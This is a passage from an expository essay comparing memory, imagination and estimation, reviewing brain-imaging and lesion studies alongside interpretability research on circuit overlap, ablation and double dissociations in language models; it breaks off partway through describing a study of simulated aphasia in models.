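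Addis's answer for semantic dementia is persuasive. Without general knowledge, a patient has no framework on which to build a new event. The same patients can recast a remembered event as a future one, so they can represent a future event when they already have a framework. This resembles repairing the café lookup by inserting a cue by hand, but the repair is imperfect because a recast memory is hardly a new event.

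Her answer for Squire's patients is weaker. She suggests that they may have recast past events, or built their scenes mainly from general knowledge that the damage had spared. Recasting would work only if they could still remember some past events. The second suggestion is more plausible. If it is right, their imagined scenes should contain little detail from particular episodes.

### Different patterns in the same place

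Brock Kirwan, Stefania Ashby and Michelle Nash used a finer method in 2014 to look for differences within the hippocampus. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Is Imagination Just Another Form of Remembering?* (2014) describes how they asked participants for 60 personal photographs from the previous five years and surveyed them about travel and leisure to find things each person had never done. In the scanner, participants either saw one of their own photographs and remembered the occasion, or saw something new to them, such as skydiving or an unfamiliar landscape, and imagined it.

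Fradera (2014), in *Remembering and imagining both engage the same key brain region*, reports on a study in which 14 participants had 8.5 seconds per picture to remember or imagine something. They then rated how vivid each memory or imagining was. The researchers kept only the trials above a vividness threshold, which removed most of the imagining trials.

A conventional comparison showed no difference in activity levels in the hippocampus between remembering and imagining. The researchers then used a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to analyze activity across many small blocks of the hippocampus. It distinguished the two tasks better than chance, though Fradera describes it as far from perfect.

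The classifier may have picked up differences in familiarity and emotion rather than the difference between remembering and imagining. The remembered photographs were familiar and mostly pleasant, while the imagined activities were new and sometimes frightening. Kirwan's team tried to control for familiarity by excluding activity that responded to novelty. Ashby said future studies should also match the pictures for emotion.

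Even if the difference does come from remembering and imagining, both theories can explain it. A modular theorist can say that each uses its own neurons and that the two groups are mixed together in the hippocampus, while a procedural theorist can say that the same neurons do both but respond differently to different cues. In the café example, a classifier could easily tell remembering from estimating by the weights alone, even though both use the same records and formula.

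A failed classifier would not have settled the matter either, because two groups of neurons could be so mixed that every block contained plenty of both. To decide between the explanations, an experimenter would have to disable the neurons most active in remembering and see whether imagining still works.

### Networks for scenes, people and speech

The core network in these studies is largely what neuroscientists call the default network, a set of regions that is active when people are not attending to a task in the outside world. Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, scanned four people 24 times each and found that it consists of two networks, which lie side by side in at least eight zones of the cortex. Only one of them is coupled to the hippocampus. Most earlier studies had averaged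 the scans of many people, which blurs such fine boundaries. (This is the neuroscientist Randy Buckner, not the philosopher Cameron Buckner.)

DiNicola, Braga and Buckner (2020), in *Parallel distributed networks dissociate episodic and social functions within the individual*, tested what the two networks do. They began with six people, each scanned four times, and used three independent samples in all. Some tasks required episodic projection (remembering one's past or imagining one's future), and others required theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think or feel). Episodic projection mainly engaged network A, which is coupled to the hippocampus, while theory of mind mainly engaged the neighbouring network B.

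This result separates thinking about events from thinking about minds, but it does not show whether remembering and imagining rely on separate modules. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* explains that researchers measure episodic projection in this task by comparing questions about a person's past with questions about the person's present, doing the same for the future, and averaging the two results. The measure therefore combines remembering and imagining before the analysis begins.

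*Functional specialization of parallel distributed networks revealed by analysis of trial-to-trial variation* (DiNicola, Ariyo and Buckner, 2022) helps to explain what the events had in common. Two online groups, of 136 and 238 people, rated how they went about answering 180 questions that ten people had answered in the scanner. Network A was more active for questions that led people to picture a scene and where things were in it, even when these were control questions that made little demand on episodic memory. Network B's activity instead rose with the social demands of the questions. So network A may be a system for constructing scenes, which remembering and imagining both happen to require.

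Other work also finds that the brain divides by subject matter. *Parallel systems for social and spatial reasoning within the cortical apex* reports that regions that respond more strongly to people or to places do so across visual, semantic and episodic tasks. In Fodor's terms, this is evidence for vertical divisions.

Some researchers doubt that the default network has this role. *A network-level test of the role of the co-activated default mode network* reports that the network was less active during episodic tasks than during visual baseline tasks, and that a network linked to executive control was involved instead. In *Multi-echo fMRI replication sample of autobiographical memory, prospection and theory of mind*, DuPre, Luh and Spreng (2016) scanned 31 young adults and separated remembering from imagining. They confirmed an earlier finding that the default network supports the two differently.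 As with Kirwan's result, the difference could lie in the parts involved or in how the brain uses them.

Anderson, Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks*, found that different kinds of imagining do not depend on the same network, though they should if imagination were one horizontal module. Eight people each completed eight scanning sessions. An earlier version of the paper, *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states* (2025), describes the 200 prompts the researchers wrote, 40 each for scenes, faces, other people's speech, inner speech and sounds. Participants had seven seconds to read a prompt, such as "Imagine an art studio", and imagine what it described.

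Imagining scenes engaged parts of the default network, and imagining speech engaged the language network. In both cases, the brain activity overlapped with that produced by seeing real scenes or hearing real speech. They overlapped mostly in association areas, which combine information from several senses, rather than in areas devoted to sight or hearing. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* reports that activity in the association areas rose with how vivid people said their imagery was.

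These results are evidence against the idea that a single network does all imagining, whatever the content. They also give some support to Addis's claim that perceiving and imagining share a process. But every prompt asked people to imagine, so the experiment could not show whether remembering a conversation uses the same part of the language network as inventing one.

### The philosophers' dispute

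Philosophers debated whether remembering and imagining are separate long before brain scanners existed. According to Addis, the medieval philosopher Ibn Sīnā held that a separate faculty recombines stored information, while Thomas Aquinas thought it simpler for the system that stores information to recombine it too. In the modern debate, continuists hold that memory and imagination differ only in degree and belong to the same natural kind, a grouping that reflects the causal structure of the world, while discontinuists put them in different kinds.

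In *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, Camillo argues that the two sides often talk past each other because things can legitimately be sorted into kinds in several ways. For example, broccoli and cauliflower belong to the same species and share genetic mechanisms, but they differ in taste, appearance and nutrients. Whether they count as the same kind depends on whether one sorts by mechanism or by observable properties.

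Camillo reads continuism as the claim that memory and imagination have the same constitutive mechanism, though their causes and effects may differ. He distinguishes a constitutive mechanism from a producing mechanism, which causes a phenomenon. When a muscle contracts, a nerve signal is the producing mechanism. The constitutive mechanism is the sliding of filaments inside the muscle, which *is* the contraction.

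This answers several objections. One mechanism could produce both remembering and imagining even if, as some discontinuists point out, memory gives us knowledge of the past in a way that imagination does not, or remembering comes with a feeling of its own.

A more serious objection is that remembering needs a causal link to the past event. Suppose a man describes falling out of a tree at the age of six. He has lost every trace of the fall and is making the story up, but by luck he gets every detail right. He doesn't seem to remember the fall, because it plays no part in producing his description. Sen Cheng and Markus Werning developed Trace Minimalism, the view that remembering requires this causal link and that memory has its own dedicated mechanism. Camillo replies that the argument for the causal requirement rests on reasoning in advance of the evidence, and that nobody has published strong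 empirical evidence for the dedicated mechanism.

The store can also meet the causal requirement for remembering without a dedicated mechanism. In the café example, the answer of £4.95 depends on the record of one visit, and changing the price in that record would change the answer. An imagined visit doesn't depend on any single record in this way, though the store uses the same parts to produce it. An answer is then a memory because of its connection to a particular record, and the procedure determines that connection.

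Camillo, however, does not think the debate has been settled in favor of continuism. Its supporters cite brain regions that are active in both remembering and imagining, and damage that impairs both. But a region could be part of the mechanism for imagining or only influence that mechanism from outside, and interfering with the region would affect imagining in either case. Camillo lists four possibilities that the evidence for continuism cannot distinguish, and they differ in the effects that brain damage should have.

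| Possibility | Damage that impairs both | Damage that impairs only one |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism constitutes both | Damage to that mechanism | None, unless one task is more demanding or needs extra input |
| Memory's mechanism feeds imagination | Damage to memory's mechanism | Damage to imagination's own mechanism |
| Imagination's mechanism feeds memory | Damage to imagination's mechanism | Damage to memory's own mechanism |
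| A common cause feeds two mechanisms | Damage to the common cause | Damage to either mechanism |

Camillo attributes the third possibility to Hassabis and Maguire, who propose that one system constructs scenes and memory adds information that marks some of them as real. That would explain P01, who kept imagination and lost memory, but not the patients with semantic dementia, who lost imagination and kept memory. The second possibility would explain the patients with semantic dementia but not P01, though Camillo suggests that imagination might switch to other sources when memory fails. Taken at face value, the common cause fits both groups of patients best. But a single mechanism remains possible if spared tissue explains P01's results and missing schemas explain those of the patients with semantic dementia.

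The second and third rows matter for testing networks because two separate modules connected in series can fail together. Damage that impairs both functions therefore does not prove that they share a mechanism.

### Where estimation fits

This research covers estimation much less. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* comes closest to comparing three functions, and it argues that a common neural system supports all of them. But in that paper, predicting the future mostly means picturing what might happen in one's own life, as when someone asked HM about the next day. That is closer to imagining an event than to estimating the price of a kettle.

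The 2009 experiment by Addis and colleagues did include a small judgement of quantity, because participants in its control task put the names of objects into a sentence in order of physical size. The control task served as the baseline, so comparing the other tasks with it would tend to hide any activity that judging size shares with remembering or imagining.

None of the experiments described here compares remembering, imagining and estimating with the same subject matter. Such an experiment could ask the same people to recall, invent and estimate the price of a coffee. The researchers would also have to control for how much of a scene each answer involved, because recalling the coffee might bring back the whole café, while estimating its price might bring only numbers to mind.

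## Comparing the components that different tasks use

Brain scans can show that remembering and imagining both engage the hippocampus, but not whether they use the same neurons there. In a neural network, a researcher can score how much each neuron contributes to each task, then count how many of the highest-scoring neurons two tasks have in common. The tasks should share most of these neurons if they use the same procedures, but few if they use separate modules.

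### How to measure overlap

The test starts with minimal pairs, which are almost identical prompts with different correct answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) paired "86 + 15 =" with "86 + 16 =", and a sentence beginning "The keys on the table" with one beginning "The key on the table". A pair for recalling prices could be two copies of the kettle receipt, one showing $42 and the other $57. Neurons that behave differently on the two prompts are responding to the detail that changes the answer.

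The next step is to score the neurons. Activation patching could do this directly, but it takes a separate run for each neuron, and the largest model that Han and colleagues studied has about 2.5 million neurons in its MLPs. They used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every neuron at once:

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

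The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would rise if a neuron's activity rose slightly. The model processes each prompt once, and a single backward pass then gives the gradients for all the neurons.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. If a neuron's activity rises from 0 to 4 but has no influence on the answer, its gradient is 0, so its score is 0. A neuron with an activity of 3 on both prompts also scores 0, even if the model could not choose a verb without it. Attribution patching therefore misses such neurons, as ordinary patching does.

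The shortcut also assumes that a neuron's effect is linear. If the effect has levelled off, the gradient is close to 0 and the neuron looks unimportant. A common remedy, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The researcher then adds up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, keeps the top fraction, and compares the lists for two tasks:

overlap = components on both lists / components on either list

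Take a network of 1,000 neurons, and keep the top 10 for recalling prices and the top 10 for estimating them. If 4 neurons are on both lists, 16 are on at least one, so the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. (The measure gives lower numbers than one might expect, since each task here shares 40% of its neurons with the other.)

Two random lists of 10 would share 0.1 neurons on average, an overlap of about 0.5%, so 25% is far above chance. But if the researcher keeps the top 300 neurons for each task, random lists will share about 90, an overlap of about 18%. An 18% overlap would be far above chance for lists of 10, but for lists of 300 it would not be evidence that the tasks share components.

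The lists of components that two tasks use can easily overlap more than random lists would, because some components matter for almost any prompt. A better baseline is the overlap between tasks that have nothing obvious in common.

### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues used that baseline in the largest such comparison described here. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In a physical task, the model might have to say whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and in a social one, whether someone who gives Wei orders is Wei's boss or subordinate. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, although researchers haven't tested people on many of these tasks in a scanner.

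They ran the tasks on six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the tasks on which it got both versions of a question right at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They scored every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons.

Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. All six models showed the pattern. A clustering program given only the overlaps came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

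In the largest model, these percentages mean that two tasks from the same domain share roughly 560 of their 2,523 top neurons, while two from different domains share roughly 140. The case for modules depends on this difference. But tasks in the same domain still rely mostly on different top neurons, and tasks in different domains share far more than two random lists of the same length, which would have two or three neurons in common.

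A high score is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues also changed the activity of the top-scoring neurons for one task while the model did another. During "86 + 15 =", for example, they made the chosen neurons behave as if the problem were "86 + 16 =". Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
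|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Some of those pair very similar tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9 to about 19 points. The result is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between its own losses and those of other domains was not statistically significant.

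The measured loss also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. Giving neurons their values from the other version of the question pushes the model towards a wrong answer, which is harsher than removing their contribution. In one 32-billion-parameter model, setting the neurons to their average activity or to zero instead reduced the accuracy loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0 and 6.2, respectively, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8 and 3.7. Losses in other domains were even smaller, so the neurons still mattered most within their own domain. But the model lost only two to four points in physical reasoning without these neurons, so it must do most of that reasoning with others.

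Disabling more neurons had more visible effects. The researchers set the top 5% of neurons for one domain to zero in the same model, then asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without the language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. These results come from a single question.

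### Could the wording explain the groups?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. The four groups might therefore reflect what the prompts are about rather than how the models reason. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It can represent the meanings of such words but cannot do most of the tasks.

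GPT-2 got both versions right on 77% of the language questions, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The three reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the model tended to prefer the same answer to both versions. The overlap between the components it used for different tasks distinguished language from reasoning, but did not distinguish the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Without the language tasks, overlap within domains was only 1.57 times the overlap across them, compared with about 4 times in the large models on the full set of tasks.

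This makes it less likely that the prompts alone produce the four groups, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than its ability to reason. It is hundreds of times smaller, so it probably also represents word meanings more crudely. And when a model hardly distinguishes the two versions of a question, attribution patching has little to measure.

In a second check, the researchers measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in wording or meaning. They used four measures, ranging from shared vocabulary to sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. When they clustered the tasks by these similarities, the clusters matched the four domains with a score of at most 0.39, half the score for clusters based on neuron overlap. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than tasks from different domains after the researchers controlled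 for prompt similarity. However, the remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Similar meaning could therefore explain a good part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

The format of the questions may also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples before the question. The scores also came from the token just before the answer, where a model about to write a number may use different neurons from one about to write "floats". Comparing the meanings of the tasks could miss the influence of both the template and the type of answer.

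Even if the four groups are real, two tasks that use different MLP neurons could fetch their information with the same attention heads, which Han and colleagues did not score. Their domains also differ mostly in subject matter. For example, working out that a duck floats and working out that Ali feels sad are both inferences from a short description. In Fodor's terms, the results support vertical modules, but they don't show whether recalling, inventing and estimating share neurons.

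### Evidence that tasks share components

The results for heads are very different from those for neurons. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were together and has to complete "Robert gave a ring to". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. The researchers traced which heads affected the answer, directly or through other heads, and kept the top 2% at each stage. The two resulting circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them, an overlap of 78%.

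In both tasks, some heads detect a word that appears twice, such as "Robert" or "pencil". This affects where "mover" heads attend, and these heads copy a word from the earlier text into the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how they direct the mover heads' attention. Three inhibition heads direct it away from the repeated name in the name task, while three other heads direct it towards the right object in the colour task.

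The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they sent an unhelpful signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit resemble the name circuit more closely, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The shared heads responded to the adjustment as they would in the name task, which is good evidence that the two tasks use a common mechanism.

Both tasks are cases of remembering, in which the model finds something in the text and repeats it, a name in one task and a colour in the other. The mover heads therefore work across subject matters and resemble a small horizontal faculty. This does not contradict the vertical groups found by Han and colleagues. The earlier work traced only paths between heads, not which MLP neurons took part, so a model could have general-purpose heads for copying and specialised neurons for physics.

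Two tasks may share components simply because every task needs them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object that earlier studies did not distinguish this possibility from a shared method of solving two particular tasks. They examined six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic, the name task and science exam questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of components, counting each head and each whole MLP block as one component. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half its prompts.

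The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, and even tasks as different as addition and science questions shared many components. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. In one of the models, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is unlikely to be a method for solving problems.

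This objection weakens the case for a common method when researchers compare only a few similar tasks. It applies less to the 78% figure, which counts only heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* also reports that, in the smallest GPT-2, the name task shares essentially no heads with a task about which years come after a given year, so the heads used in the name task are not common to all tasks.

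When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on single MLP neurons, using the same models, tasks and scoring method, the result reversed. Overlap was close to zero for every pair of tasks except two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard, from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons.

### Connections, and circuits that do each other's work

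Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five linguistic tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five tasks that needed reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found the smallest set of connections between components that preserved 85% of a model's performance when they corrupted all the other connections.

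The median overlap was 15% between two linguistic tasks, 11% between two non-linguistic tasks, and 11% between a linguistic task and a non-linguistic one, so the linguistic tasks hardly formed a group. Every circuit contained every MLP block, and most of the connections common to all the circuits were between MLPs. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Excluding the backbone shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%, so it doesn't explain all the overlap.

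Hanna and colleagues describe overlaps of 11% to 15% as low, while Han and colleagues describe an average of 12.9% as substantial. They use different units and different points of comparison. An overlap of 12.9% looks high next to the 3.0% for unrelated tasks, while 15% looks unremarkable next to 11%. A realistic maximum is also below 100%, since the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, overlapped by 43%.

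Differences in circuit size lower the maximum possible overlap further. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be about 24%.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model corrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully corrupted model. The median score was 0.11 when they ran circuits for linguistic tasks on other linguistic tasks, and 0.14 for the same test among the remaining tasks. When circuits crossed between the two groups, the median fell to 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering by these scores put all the linguistic tasks together, and the division was clearer for circuits made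 of whole components or single neurons.

One task's circuit can perform another task better than the overlap between their circuits suggests, because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance depends most on the important ones. Still, a circuit that scores 0.11 is a poor substitute for the original. The linguistic tasks share something that the other tasks lack, but they don't all use one interchangeable linguistic module.

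All of these studies change the subject matter along with the operation, and some also change the format. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, come closer to holding the material fixed. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they then learned a mask that switched off as many neurons as possible while keeping the output the same. When they tested the method on small transformers built from known programs, it recovered every relevant neuron.

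The circuits for similar operations had many neurons in common. The circuits for repeating a string, repeating its last symbol, and swapping its ends could also copy a string unchanged well. Mondorf and colleagues could combine circuits to perform operations that the separate circuits did not cover. These results are what one would expect if different operations use the same parts. But repeating a string is copying it twice, so sharing is much less surprising here than it would be for recalling and estimating. The model had also learned only string editing.

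### How the unit, threshold and contrast affect the result

The overlap figures range from almost nothing to 78%, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

| Study | Unit | What the researchers kept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Top 0.1% | 12.9% within domains, 3.0% across |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Top 5% | 14.1% within domains, 10.2% across |
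| Hanna and colleagues | Connections | Smallest set with 85% of performance | 15% between linguistic tasks, 11% across groups |
| *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* | Attention heads | Top 2% at each stage | 78% for one pair of tasks |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and whole MLP blocks | Top 10% on at least half the prompts | 56% on average |
| Li and Subramani | MLP neurons | Top 10% on at least half the prompts | Close to zero for nearly all pairs |

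The measured overlap between two tasks depends on the unit being compared. If an MLP block has eight neurons, and recalling uses neurons 1 to 4 while estimating uses neurons 5 to 8, a researcher will find complete overlap by counting blocks and none by counting neurons. MLP blocks in large models contain nearly 30,000 neurons or more, so we learn very little about two tasks from finding that both use the same block.

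Comparing smaller units can hide a procedure that two tasks share. In the café example, recalling a £5 visit and recalling a £2 visit use the same procedure but different records. If a researcher counted each record as a component, the two acts of remembering would have almost no components in common. Some researchers think MLPs store facts in a similar way, as a large set of keys and values. If so, two tasks could use mostly different neurons because they draw on different stored information, even if they handle it identically.

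Li and Subramani found that, on a typical prompt, only about 4% of the important neurons belonged to the circuit for that prompt's own task, compared with 89% of the important heads and MLP blocks. Different prompts for one task mostly used different neurons. If even two addition problems mostly use different neurons, finding different neurons for addition and grammar is weak evidence that those tasks need different procedures. Han and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, because the neurons they found for one task also affected other tasks in the same domain.

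The threshold can change the results just as much. When Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. When they kept the top 5%, it was 1.4 times. Random lists of that length would overlap by about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the 10.2% overlap between domains. In the model they used to test different thresholds, ablating the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. This looks like a shared core with specialised parts, where the most specialised neurons also have the highest scores, so lengthening the list brings in more of the core.

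The scoring method also affects which components a circuit includes. Li and Subramani scored the same components with EAP-IG and a related method, relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Comparing circuits from different studies is therefore almost uninformative unless the studies used the same method.

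Finally, which components score highly depends on what changes between the two prompts in a pair. In one of the logic tasks used by Han and colleagues, the premises stay the same and the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" Neurons that compute what follows from the premises may behave identically for both questions and score close to 0. The neurons with high scores may be those that register "right" or "wrong". In the science questions used by Li and Subramani, only the order of the answer choices changes. Components that track which letter is correct then score higher, and those that supply the scientific knowledge may score low.

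The choice of contrast could determine whether a model appears to handle prices with a shared procedure or separate modules. Suppose a model uses the same neurons to process the price on a receipt whether it is recalling or estimating, plus a few neurons that register which task the user wants. If a researcher changes the price on the receipt, separately for each task, the two lists of high-scoring neurons will be nearly identical, and the model will appear to use a shared procedure. If the researcher keeps the receipt and changes the request from "What did I pay?" to "What would this cost elsewhere?", the highest-scoring neurons will mostly be the ones that register the request. The researcher could easily mistake these for separate modules for recalling and estimating.

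Inventing a price is harder to test this way, because attribution patching requires a preferred answer and almost any price will do for a kettle in a story. A researcher could change the story so that one kettle belongs to a palace and the other to a student flat, then score the neurons that make the model favour a high price over a low one. But the model might then estimate what such a kettle usually costs, in which case the list would contain the neurons it uses for estimating.

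## Damaging neurons and directions to see which functions fail

High-scoring components respond when an answer changes, but the network may not need all of them. To find out which ones a function depends on, a researcher has to damage them and see which functions fail. Neuropsychologists have reasoned this way for decades about people with brain injuries, and many of their disputes about what such damage proves apply to networks too.

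### Single and double dissociations

Suppose a language model gets 90% of questions right both when it recalls prices and when it estimates them. A researcher damages one set of components, repairs it, and then damages another.

| | Recalling prices | Estimating prices |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to set A | 30% | 88% |
| Damage to set B | 87% | 35% |

Each row is a single dissociation, because the damage impairs one function and largely spares the other, and together the two rows form a double dissociation.

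The first row might only mean that recalling is harder. Suppose both functions use the same 100 components, and recalling needs 80 of them working while estimating needs 40. Destroying any 30 leaves 70, which is enough for estimating but not for recalling. No amount of damage to this shared pool could produce the second row.

Some results look like double dissociations but are not. Suppose light damage leaves recall at 85% and estimation at 70%, while heavy damage leaves them at 20% and 50%. Recall is higher than estimation after light damage and lower after heavy damage, but the lightly damaged model does better at both. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that a single resource can produce this pattern if the two tasks depend on it in different ways. In this example, recall would fall quickly as the resource ran out, and estimation would fall slowly. The results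 in the table pass the stricter test because damaging set A harms recall more than damaging set B does, while damaging set B harms estimation more.

Even a pattern that passes can have several explanations. Bullinaria describes two patients with reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Psychologists took this as evidence for two modules, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules. Modules that work one after the other could also explain the pattern. A single network that learns to read both regular and irregular words also makes errors like KT's when damaged.

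### A double dissociation in the café store

The café store from earlier can produce a double dissociation even though it has only one set of records and one formula. One kind of damage lowers β from 6 to 1, where β sets how much more weight the store gives to better matches. The other corrupts one record by changing the price of the second £5 visit to £25.

| | Recalling the first £5 visit | Estimating the price of a visit |
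|---|---|---|
| No damage | £4.95 | £2.90 |
| β lowered from 6 to 1 | £3.21 | £2.90 |
| Other £5 record changed to £25 | £5.00 | £4.90 |

With β at 1, the matching visit gets only 23% of the weight, so the other prices drag the recalled price down. The estimate doesn't change, because its cue fits all ten visits equally well. The false £25 raises the average by £2 but has almost no weight in the recall of a different visit. (It even moves the recalled price closer to £5, by luck.)

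A modular theorist can rightly reply that the double dissociation pointed to two separate parts, β and the records, but neither part belongs to one function. Setting β to 1 lowers the estimate for a Saturday from £4.32 to £3.39, because the store can no longer separate Saturdays from other days. Recalling the corrupted visit returns £24.51. So β matters to every lookup that must distinguish some visits from others, and a record matters to every answer that draws on it. The store seemed to have a memory part and an estimation part only because the experimenter tested one recalled price and one estimate.

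In attention, a stronger cue raises the match scores. If the same is true here, a cue six times as strong makes up for the lower β and brings the recalled price back to £4.95, but no cue can repair the corrupted record.

### Plaut's network and the replies to it

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, made a similar case with a trained network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Some brain-damaged patients read concrete words, such as "chair", better than abstract ones, such as "truth", and others show the reverse. Damage to Plaut's network produced both patterns, even though it had no separate part for each kind of word. The patients' reading is therefore not enough to show that the brain has such parts, as a modular theorist might conclude.

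*Commentary on Thomas* describes a network with feed-forward connections, which carry activity from a word's spelling towards its meaning, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back so that the network can settle on a meaning. Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, so the recurrent connections could help more with concrete words, which therefore depended less on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections did more harm to abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections did more harm to concrete ones.

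The reply about β also applies here, because the two sets of connections are separable. Bullinaria thinks Plaut is using terms differently more than reaching a different conclusion. Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that damage to a fully distributed network, in which every part contributes to every item, produces only single dissociations. Earlier reports of double dissociations in such networks came from very small ones, where a single neuron can act as a module.

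Bullinaria attributes the single dissociations to training. Training a network on "dint" also improves its reading of "tint", because both need the same changes to the weights, while training on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" slightly worse. Regular words therefore reinforce one another, so the network learns them more thoroughly and it takes more damage to make it fail on them. Words that appear very often in training are also robust. Bullinaria found that damage throughout a fully distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. An experimenter who did not match the words for frequency could mistake this for evidence of two modules.

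I side with Plaut on the practical point, whatever one calls the connections.

The double dissociation reflects a real division in the network between carrying activity forward and settling on a meaning. Naming the parts after the words that the damage impaired would misdescribe that division.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* notes that damage to either set of Plaut's connections could leave some copies of the network worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher damages a network in 1,000 random ways, and the difference between the losses on two tasks follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. About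 23 of the lesions will harm the first task at least 10 points more than the second, and about 23 will do the reverse, so choosing one lesion from each group gives a double dissociation.

Neuropsychologists can only study the patients they find, but a network researcher can report the results of all 1,000 lesions and retest those with extreme results on new questions. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering the structure of a mind, and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, patients like WB are hard to explain with some network models of reading.

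### Artificial aphasias

Several studies from 2026 damage language models and compare the results with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If a model had separate modules for grammar and meaning, damaging either one might produce symptoms similar to one of these disorders.

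*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for such damage in the attention heads of 11 models. The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on transcripts of real speakers judged how Broca-like or Wernicke-like each answer was. The researchers ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then removed them in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%. They then put back any heads that they had not needed to remove.

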